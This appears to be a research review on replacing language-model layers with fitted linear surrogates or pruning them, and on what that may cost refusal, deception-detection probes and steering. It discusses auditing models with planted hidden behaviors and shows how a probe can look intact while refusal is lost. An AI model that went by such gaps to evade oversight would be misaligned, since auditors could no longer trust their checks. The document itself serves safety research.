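# How much safety-relevant behavior language models lose when layers are replaced by linear surrogates

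## Linear surrogates and how to measure what they lose

A linear surrogate is a matrix and an offset that replace part of a neural network. Researchers record the inputs and outputs of a component of a language model, fit the matrix and offset to those records, and then run the model with the fitted map in the component's place. The map takes less computation than the component and is much easier to analyze, but it makes errors that could make the model less safe. A model with surrogates might predict text almost as well as the original but refuse fewer harmful requests, or stop responding to interventions that worked on the original.

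The question matters particularly to auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors, and several of the tools it gives its automated auditor treat a model's internal state as close to linear. A steering vector pushes the state in a fixed direction. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the state as a sum of a few active features out of many. The logit lens takes the matrix that normally produces the model's final prediction and applies it to an intermediate layer. Peiris (2026) lists emotion vectors and sparse autoencoder features among the tools in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model.

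Such tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 165 papers using the phrase by the end of 2024 and 612 a year later. A substantial fraction of that work justifies its methods by assuming linearity, and the survey warns that this justification is weaker when the assumption is untested. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the linear assumption as the basis of most steering methods, while *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) acknowledges that linear features may not be enough to steer every type of behavior.

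Auditors have other options, such as natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an analysis that used them. The more linear tools do not always help. Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviors in 56 models and counted how often their auditor found them. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access, but only 22.3% when they added a steering vector for honesty. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders made little difference. A good linear approximation of a model would therefore not be enough for a good audit.

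Nobody seems to have fitted least-squares surrogates to a chat model's layers and then measured refusal, deception detection and steering together. The evidence comes from related experiments, many of which measured something else, usually how well the altered model predicts text.

### The parts of a transformer layer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. Layers then update the vectors one after another. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, write a layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as two steps:

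h ← h + attention(norm(h))

h ← h + feed-forward(norm(h))

Here h is the vector at one token position and "norm" rescales it. Attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward block, also called an MLP, works on each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector, and this running sum is the residual stream.

In its classic form the feed-forward block computes

g(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

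where φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. ReLU, for instance, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Take φ away and the two matrices multiply out into one, so that a linear surrogate would be exact. Many recent models use a gated version, which multiplies two projections of the input together, number by number, and so has a second source of nonlinearity.

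Replacing a standard block with a single matrix reduces the multiplications per token from about 8d² to d², where d is the width of the input vector. The block's first matrix expands the vector from width d to 4d and the second brings it back to d, with each step taking about 4d² multiplications.

### The best linear fit and its remainder

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block*, splits the block's output into two parts:

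g(x) = Wx + b + ρ(x)

Of all such maps, Wx + b (strictly an affine map, because of the offset b) has the smallest average squared error over the inputs that the block receives. The rest of the block's output, ρ(x), is called the nonlinear residual and is unrelated to the residual stream.

Ordinary least squares gives W and b directly. In the form that Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use, transposed to match the notation above:

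W = Cov[g(x), x] Cov[x]⁻¹

b = E[g(x)] − W E[x]

Cov[x] measures how the input coordinates vary together, Cov[g(x), x] measures how the output varies with them, and E is an average. With one input and one output, the solution is the slope and intercept of an ordinary regression line. Belrose and Rigg assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution or a mixture of Gaussians, and calculate the averages analytically. Whipp estimates them from a model's activations on real text. He also solves the equations exactly instead of training the linear layer by gradient descent, which can stop far short of the best fit on transformer activations and make a nearly linear block look nonlinear.

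On the data used for the fit, ρ(x) averages zero and has no correlation with any input coordinate. If some correlation remained, a slightly different W would exploit it and reduce the error. The variance of the output therefore splits cleanly into a linear part and a remainder, and the share that the linear part explains is

R² = 1 − Var[ρ(x)] / Var[g(x)]

with variances summed over all output coordinates. Whipp calls this share linear recoverability and computes it on held-out text, meaning text that played no part in the fit. A value of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces the block perfectly. A value of 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the average output, and on held-out text a bad fit can score below zero. Belrose and Rigg report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained.

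One problem with this measure is that W and b are optimized for a particular stream of text. Whipp fitted his main surrogates on Wikipedia articles, which presumably contain few requests that a chat model should refuse, so errors on such requests would have little effect on the fit.

The score also depends on what the linear map predicts. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) fitted linear maps from the residual stream at one layer to the stream at the next and found scores around 0.99. Linearity dropped sharply when the incoming stream was subtracted and only what the layer had added was scored. The full stream scores high because most of it is carried over from the previous layer. If a layer's contribution has 2% of the stream's variance and no correlation with it, copying the input unchanged explains about 98% of the variance at the next layer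 but captures nothing of what the layer did. Linear recoverability avoids this problem because it scores the block's own output.

### Four meanings of "linear"

A linear surrogate in the strict sense replaces a component in a running model. It applies the same matrix W and offset b to every input, and later layers receive its output, including any errors, instead of the original component's. Yom Din and colleagues replaced attention, feed-forward blocks, normalization and whole runs of layers in this way, using a matrix without an offset. Their substitute for attention processes each position separately, so tokens can't exchange information in the layers where it is used. They measured how often the altered model's top prediction matched the original's, which bears on safety only indirectly.

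Affine stitching connects two models by running both on the same text and fitting an affine map from one model's activations to the other's, often to transfer a probe or steering vector. Transferring only a vector leaves all the nonlinear layers in both models in place. A good fit is evidence that the two models arrange information in similar ways, though each may have computed that information in a highly nonlinear way.

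It is also possible to linearize a model around a single input x₀, by calculus:

g(x) ≈ g(x₀) + J(x₀)(x − x₀)

J(x₀) is the matrix of derivatives at x₀, and it changes with the input. This makes the local approximation much more flexible than a surrogate, which uses the same W and b for every input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the local approximation is exact near any x₀ that isn't on a boundary between pieces, even if no single W and b come close to fitting the whole network.

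A linear probe reads a property off a model's activations without changing the computation. The simplest version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the activation at each token by a learned weight vector w, averages the results over the text and adds an offset. It then maps this score to a value between 0 and 1, and the system raises a flag if the value passes a threshold. The probe needs little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations, and as *Undercurrent* (2026) points out, it can raise the flag before the model has written anything objectionable. Google DeepMind's work on such probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks informed the ones it deployed in Gemini. Several of the best performers in its tests were nonlinear because they first passed the activations through a small network.

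A linear probe's success at layer 20 is not evidence that layers 1 to 19 are linear, because those layers may have done a great deal of nonlinear computation to make the property linearly readable. Probe accuracy also depends on how the property is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello, in which linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%. Their survey also distinguishes between a feature being linearly readable and the model using it, and only an intervention can establish that the model uses it.

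"Linear attention" refers to attention variants whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with its square as in standard attention. Their output is still not a linear map of their input, because they multiply together quantities that all depend on that input.

### Measuring behavior

R² describes activations. Whether a model has kept a safety behavior takes other measures, and each of them can miss something.

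The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines. Reports should give it separately for harmful and benign prompts, because a damaged model that declines everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 calls declining benign prompts "over-refusal". The two rates can move independently. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

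AUROC is the usual measure for a detector such as a probe. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case (say, a deceptive answer) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not reflect a shift that moves all of them below the threshold at which a deployed system would act.

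A steering vector is added to a model's activations to change its behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues built an honesty vector by computing the difference in last-token activations between paired honest and dishonest responses, then added it at every token position in layer 40. To test whether steering still works after linear surrogates replace layers, one would apply the same vector at the same strength before and after the replacement and compare the change in behavior.

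Perplexity is the most common measure in the studies of surrogates and the least specific to safety. It measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Because perplexity averages over every token, rare failures barely change it. Suppose a surrogate makes the right token 150 times less likely at one position in 10,000 and changes nothing elsewhere. Perplexity rises by only about 0.05%, but the damage could be severe if that position determines whether the model refuses a request.

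### A conjunction that a good fit loses

The same thing can happen to R², as a small invented example shows. Let h be 1 when a request names a dangerous substance and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 when the request asks for instructions and 0 otherwise. The two features are independent, and each is present in 10% of requests. One unit in a feed-forward block outputs 1 when both are present, which happens in 1% of requests, and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU neuron can compute this exactly, as ReLU(2h + 2c − 3).

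The least-squares formulas need only a few quantities. The variance of h is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Its covariance with the unit's output is 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.009. The coefficient on h is therefore 0.009 / 0.09 = 0.1, and by symmetry the coefficient on c is the same. The average output is 0.01, so the offset is 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.01 = −0.01. The best linear fit is

0.1h + 0.1c − 0.01

| Features present | Share of requests | True output | Surrogate | Nonlinear residual |
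|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| One of the two | 18% | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Both | 1% | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

In the one case the unit is meant to detect, the surrogate outputs 0.19 instead of 1. The nonlinear residual has variance 0.0081 and the unit's output has variance 0.0099, so R² for this unit is about 0.18, which is low enough to alert anyone who looked at the unit alone.

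If the block also has a second output that is perfectly linear and has variance 1, the total variance becomes 1.0099 and the surrogate's error stays at 0.0081. R² for the block is then about 0.992, even though the surrogate misses about four fifths of the conjunction's variance.

Rarer features make the mismatch worse. If each feature is present in 1% of requests, the surrogate gives about 0.02 when both are present, and the block's R² is 0.9999. When each is present in half of requests, the surrogate gives 0.75 and R² is about 0.95. The result therefore depends on the text researchers use for the fit, and a sample rich in harmful requests could produce a surrogate that looks worse on average but keeps more of the behavior.

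The effect of this loss on the model's behavior depends on later layers. Suppose a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the unit exceeds 0.5. The original model then refuses every request with both features, whereas the model with the surrogate refuses none. The surrogate still gives a higher output for requests with both features (0.19) than for requests with only one (0.09), so a probe on this unit would score an AUROC of 1. An auditor relying on that probe could find the information intact even though the model no longer acts on it. A short fine-tuning run after the substitution, which researchers call healing, might repair the behavior by lowering the later layer's threshold to about 0.14. Noisy activations would make the repair harder, because the gap between "both" and "one of the two" has shrunk from 1 to 0.1.

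No choice of W and b avoids this, because in a linear map the effect of one feature never depends on whether another is present, and a conjunction consists of that dependence. Whipp tested for it by hiding two separate halves of the input and checking whether the response collapsed multiplicatively. The best linear map scored 0.000. He also found a real GPT-2 block with an overall R² of 0.996 but a median R² of only 0.16 across output coordinates, so a few large coordinates can inflate an average in practice too. His tests covered activations and perplexity, but not refusal, probes for deception, or steering.

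The example shows that a behavior could have this form, but whether refusal or deception in a real model does is an empirical question, and the limited evidence is mixed. Razzhigaev and colleagues hypothesize that rare, strongly nonlinear features on a few tokens have a large influence on what models do. They found that the errors of the linear fit have a long tail in some layers of OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, which is suggestive but involves no safety behavior. Work on the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts, suggests that refusal is simpler, with one direction governing much of it. Even then, earlier layers may use conjunctions to compute the model's position along that direction, and a surrogate could be replacing one of those layers.

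## Replacing feed-forward blocks with their best linear fit

In 2023, Yom Din and colleagues replaced parts of a 24-layer GPT-2 with fitted matrices. The final prediction changed more when they replaced the feed-forward blocks than when they replaced attention, even though their substitute for attention prevents tokens from exchanging information. A year later, Razzhigaev and colleagues replaced the most linear layers of models such as OPT-1.3B with linear maps trained to imitate those layers. Perplexity rose less than when they removed the layers without replacing them.

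Two studies from 2026 isolated the cost of making a single feed-forward block linear, which neither of the studies discussed above did. Whipp surveyed every block of three small models, and Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced blocks in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. All of these are small base models, trained to predict text but without safety training, so they have no trained refusal behavior to lose. The 2026 studies also didn't measure refusal, deception detection or steering, so their evidence on those behaviors is indirect.

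### Twelve blocks in three small models

Whipp's three models each have 12 layers and vectors of width 768. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m both use the GELU activation function, a smooth variant of ReLU. The third, llama-160m, has gated feed-forward blocks.

For each block, he ran the unmodified model over Wikipedia text and saved the block's input and output at 15,000 to 30,000 token positions. He solved the least-squares equations for W and b on 80% of the pairs and computed R² on the other 20%. Then he replaced the block in the model with the fitted map, changed nothing else, and measured perplexity on test text.

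| Block | GPT-2 R² | Pythia-160m R² | llama-160m R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

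The three profiles have little in common. GPT-2 is almost perfectly linear at block 2 and strongly nonlinear at block 8, while Pythia-160m mostly becomes more linear with depth. The difference is especially clear at block 1, where GPT-2's surrogate has an R² of 0.95 and raises perplexity by 1.1 points, while Pythia-160m's has an R² of 0.45 and raises it by 63 points.

Whipp concludes that linearity is something each model learns, not a consequence of its architecture. His comparison rules out the activation function as the explanation, but the two models also differ in layout. GPT-2 runs attention first and then the feed-forward block, whereas Pythia runs them in parallel on the same input. Balogh, who also found Pythia models harder to linearize, thinks the parallel layout is a likely cause, along with the way Pythia encodes token positions. Nobody has trained two models that differ only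 in layout, so the question is open. Either way, a profile measured on one model is a poor predictor of another model's profile.

Block 1 of GPT-2 also shows why Whipp solved for the maps exactly. After 3,000 steps of gradient descent, a map trained for this block had an R² of only about 0.25, compared with 0.95 for the exact solution. The input directions in which activations vary most limit the step size, so gradient descent learns slowly along directions in which they vary little. In this block the largest and smallest variances differ by a factor of about 30 million, and a plain linear layer needs around 50,000 steps to converge.

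The exact solution is also limited by its need for plenty of data. Whipp tested two blocks of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B and found an R² of only 0.04 to 0.07, with a negative R² for the median output coordinate. He takes this as a sign of strong nonlinearity, though he calls the result only directional. Overfitting could explain part of the low R². Each output coordinate has 2,049 coefficients, and if he used as many tokens as in his main survey, he had only about 6 to 12 tokens per coefficient. With so little data, a coordinate with no linear structure would have an R² of roughly −0.1 to −0.2 on held-out text.

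### What the linear fit leaves out

The nonlinear residual ρ(x) could still have a simple form. The conjunction in the earlier example is a product of two features, so if a block mostly computed a few conjunctions, adding a few products to the linear map would capture them. Whipp tested this with a bilinear probe, training an extra term with 16 products, each multiplying one weighted sum of the inputs by another. He kept W and b fixed, so any gain in R² must come from the products.

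The gain was tiny, with a median under 0.01 and a maximum of 0.13 across all 36 blocks. Blocks with a larger residual did not gain more (correlation 0.004). The gated blocks of llama-160m generally did no better, despite their built-in multiplication.

This rules out a handful of strong pairwise interactions as the source of most of the residual, but a large number of weak ones could still account for it, because each block has 3,072 hidden units and the probe has only 16 products. The test would also miss rare conjunctions, which barely affect R². However, a small gain in R² can greatly improve the model's predictions. In block 0 of llama-160m, the products raised R² by 0.002 but reduced the rise in perplexity caused by the replacement from 76 points to 43.

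Higher-degree polynomials also fit badly. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the residual in the smallest GPT-2, using the tokens where the residual was largest. The polynomials explained at most 6% of its variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Belrose and Rigg's quadratics explained over 95% of the output variance of a network, but that network only had to recognize handwritten digits.

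In Balogh's interpretation, many neurons act as switches, which smooth curves approximate poorly. His polynomials may instead have lacked the right inputs, since he gave them only the 50 directions in which the block's input varies most. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that such a reduction can discard most of what a model uses. When he kept only the 64 highest-variance directions of GPT-2's residual stream, which hold about 99% of the variance, perplexity rose from 47 to 524. Balogh did get similar results with 10 to 100 directions, but even 100 is a small part of the 768 the block receives.

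### Single replacements in larger models

Balogh used nearly the same method as Whipp, fitting each surrogate on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text with slight regularization. He reports the percentage increase in perplexity when a surrogate replaces one block.

| Model | Parameters | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345M | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% |
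| GPT-2 Large | 774M | layer 5, +0.38% | layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162M | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 405M | layer 12, +3.1% | layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | layer 6, +7.4% | layer 2, +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513.2% |

The figures for GPT-2 Medium exclude layer 0, where he calls the damage catastrophic. He also writes that every model has middle layers that can be replaced with under 4% damage, but his numbers for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B don't support this. He tested only five or six layers in those models, so some of the untested layers may fall under 4%.

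The GPT-2 results seem to conflict with Whipp's. In the smallest GPT-2, the middle blocks are the least linear, with R² values as low as 0.22, but in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, replacing a middle block raises perplexity by only a few percent. The difference in model size might fully explain the conflict. However, R² and perplexity also measure different things and can give conflicting results even within a single model.

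R² compares the surrogate's error with the variance of the block's own output. The rest of the model receives the error itself, added to the residual stream. Balogh measured the average size of this error in the smallest GPT-2, the same model in which Whipp measured R²:

| GPT-2 block | R² (Whipp) | Average size of the residual (Balogh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 11.9 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 22.8 |
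| 11 | 0.71 | 44.1 |

Blocks 2 and 4 have almost the same average error, although block 2 has a much higher R² because of a single large output coordinate. Block 11 has a decent R², but its error is about twice as large as block 8's. An error's effect depends on its direction as well as its size, and on how large the residual stream is at that point and what later layers do with the error.

Replacing a block with a linear surrogate can raise perplexity sharply even when the R² is high. Block 0 of llama-160m has an R² of 0.96, but its surrogate raises perplexity by 76 points from a base of about 41, nearly tripling it. Block 3 has an R² of 0.98, and its surrogate adds 40 points. GPT-2's block 0 has a lower R² of 0.79, but its surrogate adds only 2.6. Whipp suggests that models are sensitive to small errors in early blocks, whether or not those blocks are close to linear.

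Replacing a block can also have little effect on perplexity because the block contributed little to prediction. One way to check is to delete the block. Balogh did this with the last feed-forward block of the smallest GPT-2, and perplexity rose by only 16.9%. Without a comparison like this for each layer, a 2% rise after replacement could mean that the linear map is a good substitute or that the model hardly needed the block. The linear map clearly helped in one case. Salfati replaced the entire final layer of Mistral 7B, including attention, and perplexity rose by 1.71 points, compared with 3.05 when he deleted only that layer's feed-forward block.

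### Where the cost falls

Balogh also measured how much the surrogate increased the loss at each position, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase was only 0.003. The 95th percentile was 0.45, meaning that at one position in 20 the correct token became at least 1.6 times less likely.

Those few positions can account for nearly all of the increase in loss. They add at least 0.05 × 0.45 ≈ 0.023 to the average loss, and a 2.5% rise in perplexity, the top of the range he gives for layers 2 to 15, corresponds to an average increase of about 0.025. At the other positions, small increases and decreases in loss must roughly cancel out. If the first tokens of a refusal were among the badly affected positions, we could not tell from the perplexity figure.

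Most positions seem not to need the nonlinearity, so Balogh trained a gate that chooses either the surrogate or the original block at each position. The simplest version is a logistic regression on the block's input. For training, Balogh labeled a position safe to linearize if its measured increase in loss was at or below the median.

The gates are bad at predicting which positions need the full block, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.61. Even so, in GPT-2 they sent 25–56% of positions through the surrogate with less than a 1% increase in perplexity. Much of this success probably comes from how little perplexity rises when these layers are replaced, whichever positions are chosen. If using a surrogate everywhere raises perplexity by 2%, using it at a random 40% of positions would raise it by about 0.8%. At 4 of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium, the gated model had lower perplexity than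 the original. The largest improvement was only 0.1%, and the gate for each layer was chosen as the best of four, so some of that may be luck.

Further tests didn't support the early impression that the gate separates function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinear block at layer 12 and looked for them in other text. Of the 149 found in different Wikipedia articles, only 47 still needed it. The correlation between how much the linear replacement hurt a token in the two sets of articles was 0.04, and between Wikipedia and fiction it was −0.06. A gate given only what the context had contributed to the activation did about as well as one given the full activation.

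A safety team therefore couldn't protect refusal by listing dangerous words and running the full block whenever one appears. The team could train a gate on refusals instead of next-token loss, but nobody appears to have tried this.

### Replacing several blocks at once

When surrogates replace several blocks, their errors add up. Each surrogate also receives inputs distorted by the earlier ones, so its inputs differ from the data it was fitted to. Salfati saw both effects with surrogates for whole layers. Over five successive replacements, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151 points.

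In *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the activation function in Falcon-7B's feed-forward blocks with a straight line. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 75% to zero. This replacement is more restrictive than fitting the best W and b for a whole block, so least-squares surrogates might have done somewhat better. Hu and colleagues propose a system that uses a line only in the range where most of a neuron's inputs fall, and recomputes the neuron exactly when a predictor detects an input outside that range. With this fallback, the model ran up to 1.6 times faster and lost 10.9% in accuracy.

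Balogh replaced 12 of the 24 feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Medium, first all at once and then one by one. Replacing them all at once raised perplexity by 246%, and 300 steps of fine-tuning reduced the increase to 72%. In the one-by-one version, he worked outward from the middle of the network and fine-tuned the rest of the model for 50 steps after each replacement. Perplexity stayed below the original model's for the first four replacements and matched it at five. It was 20.6% higher at eight and 71.9% higher at twelve, after a final round of fine-tuning. Both methods ended with about the same perplexity, but the one-by-one results show that the first few replacements did much less damage than the rest.

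Balogh concludes that the middle blocks were "actively harmful" to the original model. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning on Wikipedia-style text improves perplexity on Wikipedia-style text. Whipp controlled for this using GPT-2's block 1. Training the block's surrogate on Wikipedia for 200 steps moved perplexity from 0.77 points above the original model's to 6.92 points below it, but giving the original block the same training lowered perplexity by 20.70 points.

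In a longer experiment with a similar result, Balogh made four blocks linear and fine-tuned the model on a much larger sample of Wikipedia, ending 13.5% below the original perplexity. A control model with the same training budget but no surrogates did slightly better, at 14.8% below. Only a gated version, which could still use the original blocks, beat the control, at 17.3% below. Selective use of surrogates may therefore help a little, but there is no good evidence that removing the nonlinearity completely does.

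### Text unlike the fitting data

The longer experiment also gives the best available hint about how surrogates might behave on unusual prompts. Balogh fitted the four surrogates on Wikipedia, then tested the model on Wikipedia and on the fiction passages in LAMBADA. The table shows the change in perplexity from the original model.

| Stage | Wikipedia | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Four surrogates, no fine-tuning | +17.9% | +36.7% |
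| After 200 steps on Wikipedia | −1.0% | +23.7% |
| After 800 steps | −4.8% | +43.3% |
| After 2,000 steps | −10.2% | +38.6% |
| Gates added, all other weights frozen | −17.3% | +19.7% |

LAMBADA perplexity had already risen 36.7% before any fine-tuning, and the increase was only slightly larger at the end. This contradicts Balogh's claim that the damage came from fine-tuning, which made the model specialize in Wikipedia, and not from linearization. Fine-tuning does seem to have had some effect, as LAMBADA perplexity first improved and then got worse while Wikipedia perplexity kept falling.

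The last row is even stronger evidence against his explanation. In that phase he froze the fine-tuned weights and trained only the gates, which restored part of the nonlinear computation in the four blocks, and the damage on LAMBADA fell by about half. If specialized weights were the main problem, restoring some of that computation should not have helped so much.

The surrogates may have done worse on fiction because they were fitted too closely to Wikipedia, in which case fitting them on more varied text would help. Another possible explanation is that LAMBADA needs more nonlinear computation, since its passages are meant to require understanding of a broad context. In that case, no choice of fitting data would fully solve the problem. Fitting a second set of surrogates on fiction and testing both sets on both kinds of text would help distinguish these explanations.

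Other results don't settle whether a surrogate fitted on one kind of text works on another. Whipp found very similar R² profiles on Wikipedia, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. This shows that a block is about equally linear on each source, but he fitted new surrogates for each, so it doesn't show that one surrogate works on all of them. Yom Din and colleagues did apply maps fitted on one source to another. Agreement with GPT-2's own top prediction fell by 8% when they moved maps from Wikipedia to news articles, and by 5.5% in the other direction. These losses are modest, but news articles and Wikipedia are fairly similar kinds of writing.

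Harmful requests and attempts to trick a model into answering them differ from Wikipedia much more than news or novels do. A chat model also receives them in special formatting that the fitting text would not contain. If switching to ordinary fiction can double the increase in perplexity, a test on the fitting corpus could badly underestimate the errors on such prompts. Perplexity on harmful prompts would still measure safety only indirectly, because a model can predict their wording well and answer them anyway.

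### Models with safety training

Nobody seems to have repeated Whipp's or Balogh's measurements on an instruction-tuned model, and there is some reason to expect different results. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that layers became less linear on average during pretraining but more linear during fine-tuning, in all seven models they tested. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B on a dataset of human preferences for helpful answers raised its linearity score by 0.19 (with the incoming residual stream subtracted). This trained the model to score answers rather than write them, so chat training may not have the same effect. If it does, surrogates could fit chat models better on average than base models.

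In the closest experiment on safety-trained models, *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted, rather than linearized, groups of feed-forward blocks between related models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and counted how many malicious prompts the resulting model refused. Several groups affected refusal, but the one around layers 8 to 11 was the most consistently important in both model families. On one benchmark, the model refused 7 of 30 prompts after receiving this group and between 1 and 6 after receiving any other. These counts are small, and transplants show that a block's weights affect refusal without showing whether a linear map could preserve that effect.

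Layers 8 to 11 are also among the layers in Pythia-2.8B that raise perplexity least when linearized. Balogh found an increase of less than 4% for each layer from 7 to 15. The models are different, and the overlap may be a coincidence. But choosing which blocks to replace by perplexity alone could mean replacing the ones that matter most for refusal.

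## Removing whole layers and bridging the gap with a linear map

Deleting a layer is also a linear substitution. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if a layer is missing, the stream reaches the next layer unchanged. This is the same as replacing the layer with the map Wx + b, where W is the identity matrix and b is zero. It is the crudest linear surrogate because nothing is fitted. Engineers delete layers to make models smaller and faster, a practice called depth pruning. Several groups have recently shown that putting a matrix in place of the deleted layers can undo much of the damage.

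The groups that developed these matrices measured perplexity and benchmark accuracy, so their results bear on safety only indirectly. The closest study to a direct test is *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), in which Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues deleted layers from four small chat models and measured refusal before and after.

### Choosing layers to delete

Let h be the residual stream just before a run of layers and h′ the stream just after it. Then

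h′ = h + u

where u is the sum of everything those layers add. If the layers are deleted, the next surviving layer receives h instead of h′, and the error is exactly u.

Most methods therefore select layers that change the residual stream very little. A common score, Block Influence, is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output. It doesn't measure how the change affects the model's behavior. If a layer adds a component at right angles to the stream and a tenth as long, its Block Influence is only about 0.005. That component could lie along the refusal direction, and later layers could amplify it.

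Testing layers one at a time for their effect on refusal might not solve this problem. *Localizing Safety Alignment* describes six experiments that inserted blocks from a safety-trained model, one after another, into a model without safety training. In five of the six, adding another block sometimes reduced refusal. If the effects of inserting blocks don't add up, the effect of removing several may also differ from the sum of their individual effects.

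### Three maps for the gap

Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, fit a matrix T to the output of the last feed-forward block before the gap. Write h = y + m, where m is that block's output and y is the stream just before m is added. The next surviving layer then receives

y + Tm

and the least-squares solution for T is

T = E[(h′ − y)mᵀ] E[mmᵀ]⁻¹

The block's final step is a matrix multiplication, so T can be merged into it and the pruned model needs no extra parameters. But T takes only m as input, so if the deleted layers would have strengthened a signal carried by y, T can reproduce that effect only to the extent that m predicts it.

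LinearPatch, from Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, acts on the whole stream but has far fewer adjustable numbers. Chen and colleagues noticed that activations on the two sides of a gap differ in size, so they rescale each coordinate by the ratio of its average magnitude after the gap to its average magnitude before it. A few special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of a text, have activations over 1,000 and distort these ratios. A fixed rotation H spreads the outliers over all coordinates before the rescaling and is undone afterwards:

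HDHᵀh

D is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors, so a model of width 4,096 has 4,096 numbers to estimate, compared with 16.8 million in a full matrix. LinearPatch can scale the stream along directions fixed in advance, but it has very little freedom to learn anything specific, such as writing along the refusal direction when certain other features are present.

Ghosted Layers removes both restrictions. Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, fit a full matrix to the whole stream:

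(I + M)h, with M = E[uhᵀ] E[hhᵀ]⁻¹

Here I is the identity, which carries the old stream forward, and M is the best linear prediction of what the deleted layers would have added. This is the linear surrogate defined earlier, applied to a run of layers and without the offset b, which none of the three methods uses. Yun and colleagues prove that no other matrix applied to h gives a smaller squared error on the fitting data. They describe LinearPatch as a restricted solution to the same problem, but its scaling factors come from ratios of magnitudes and don't minimize squared error even within the restricted family.

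The comparison used the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, with the same consecutive layers deleted for every method. Accuracy is the average over nine multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and reading comprehension, where guessing would score about 36%. Perplexity is the average over three text collections.

| Bridge | Accuracy, 7 of 32 layers deleted | Perplexity | Accuracy, 11 of 32 deleted | Perplexity |
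|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 2,398 | 44.7% | 5,828 |
| LinearPatch | 53.3% | 66 | 52.4% | 253 |
| ReplaceMe (least squares) | 59.7% | 36 | 51.6% | 204 |
| Ghosted Layers | 60.0% | 28 | 53.9% | 74 |

The original model scored 67.8% with a perplexity of 8.5. A linear map therefore recovers up to about 70% of the accuracy lost by deleting seven layers, but perplexity remains more than three times that of the original model.

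The choice of layers can matter as much as the choice of map. Chen and colleagues report that LLaMA-3-8B kept 94% of its question-answering accuracy when they deleted five layers and added LinearPatch, and 91% without the patch. When they deleted seven layers, the patched model kept 88% with one layer-selection method and 74% with another.

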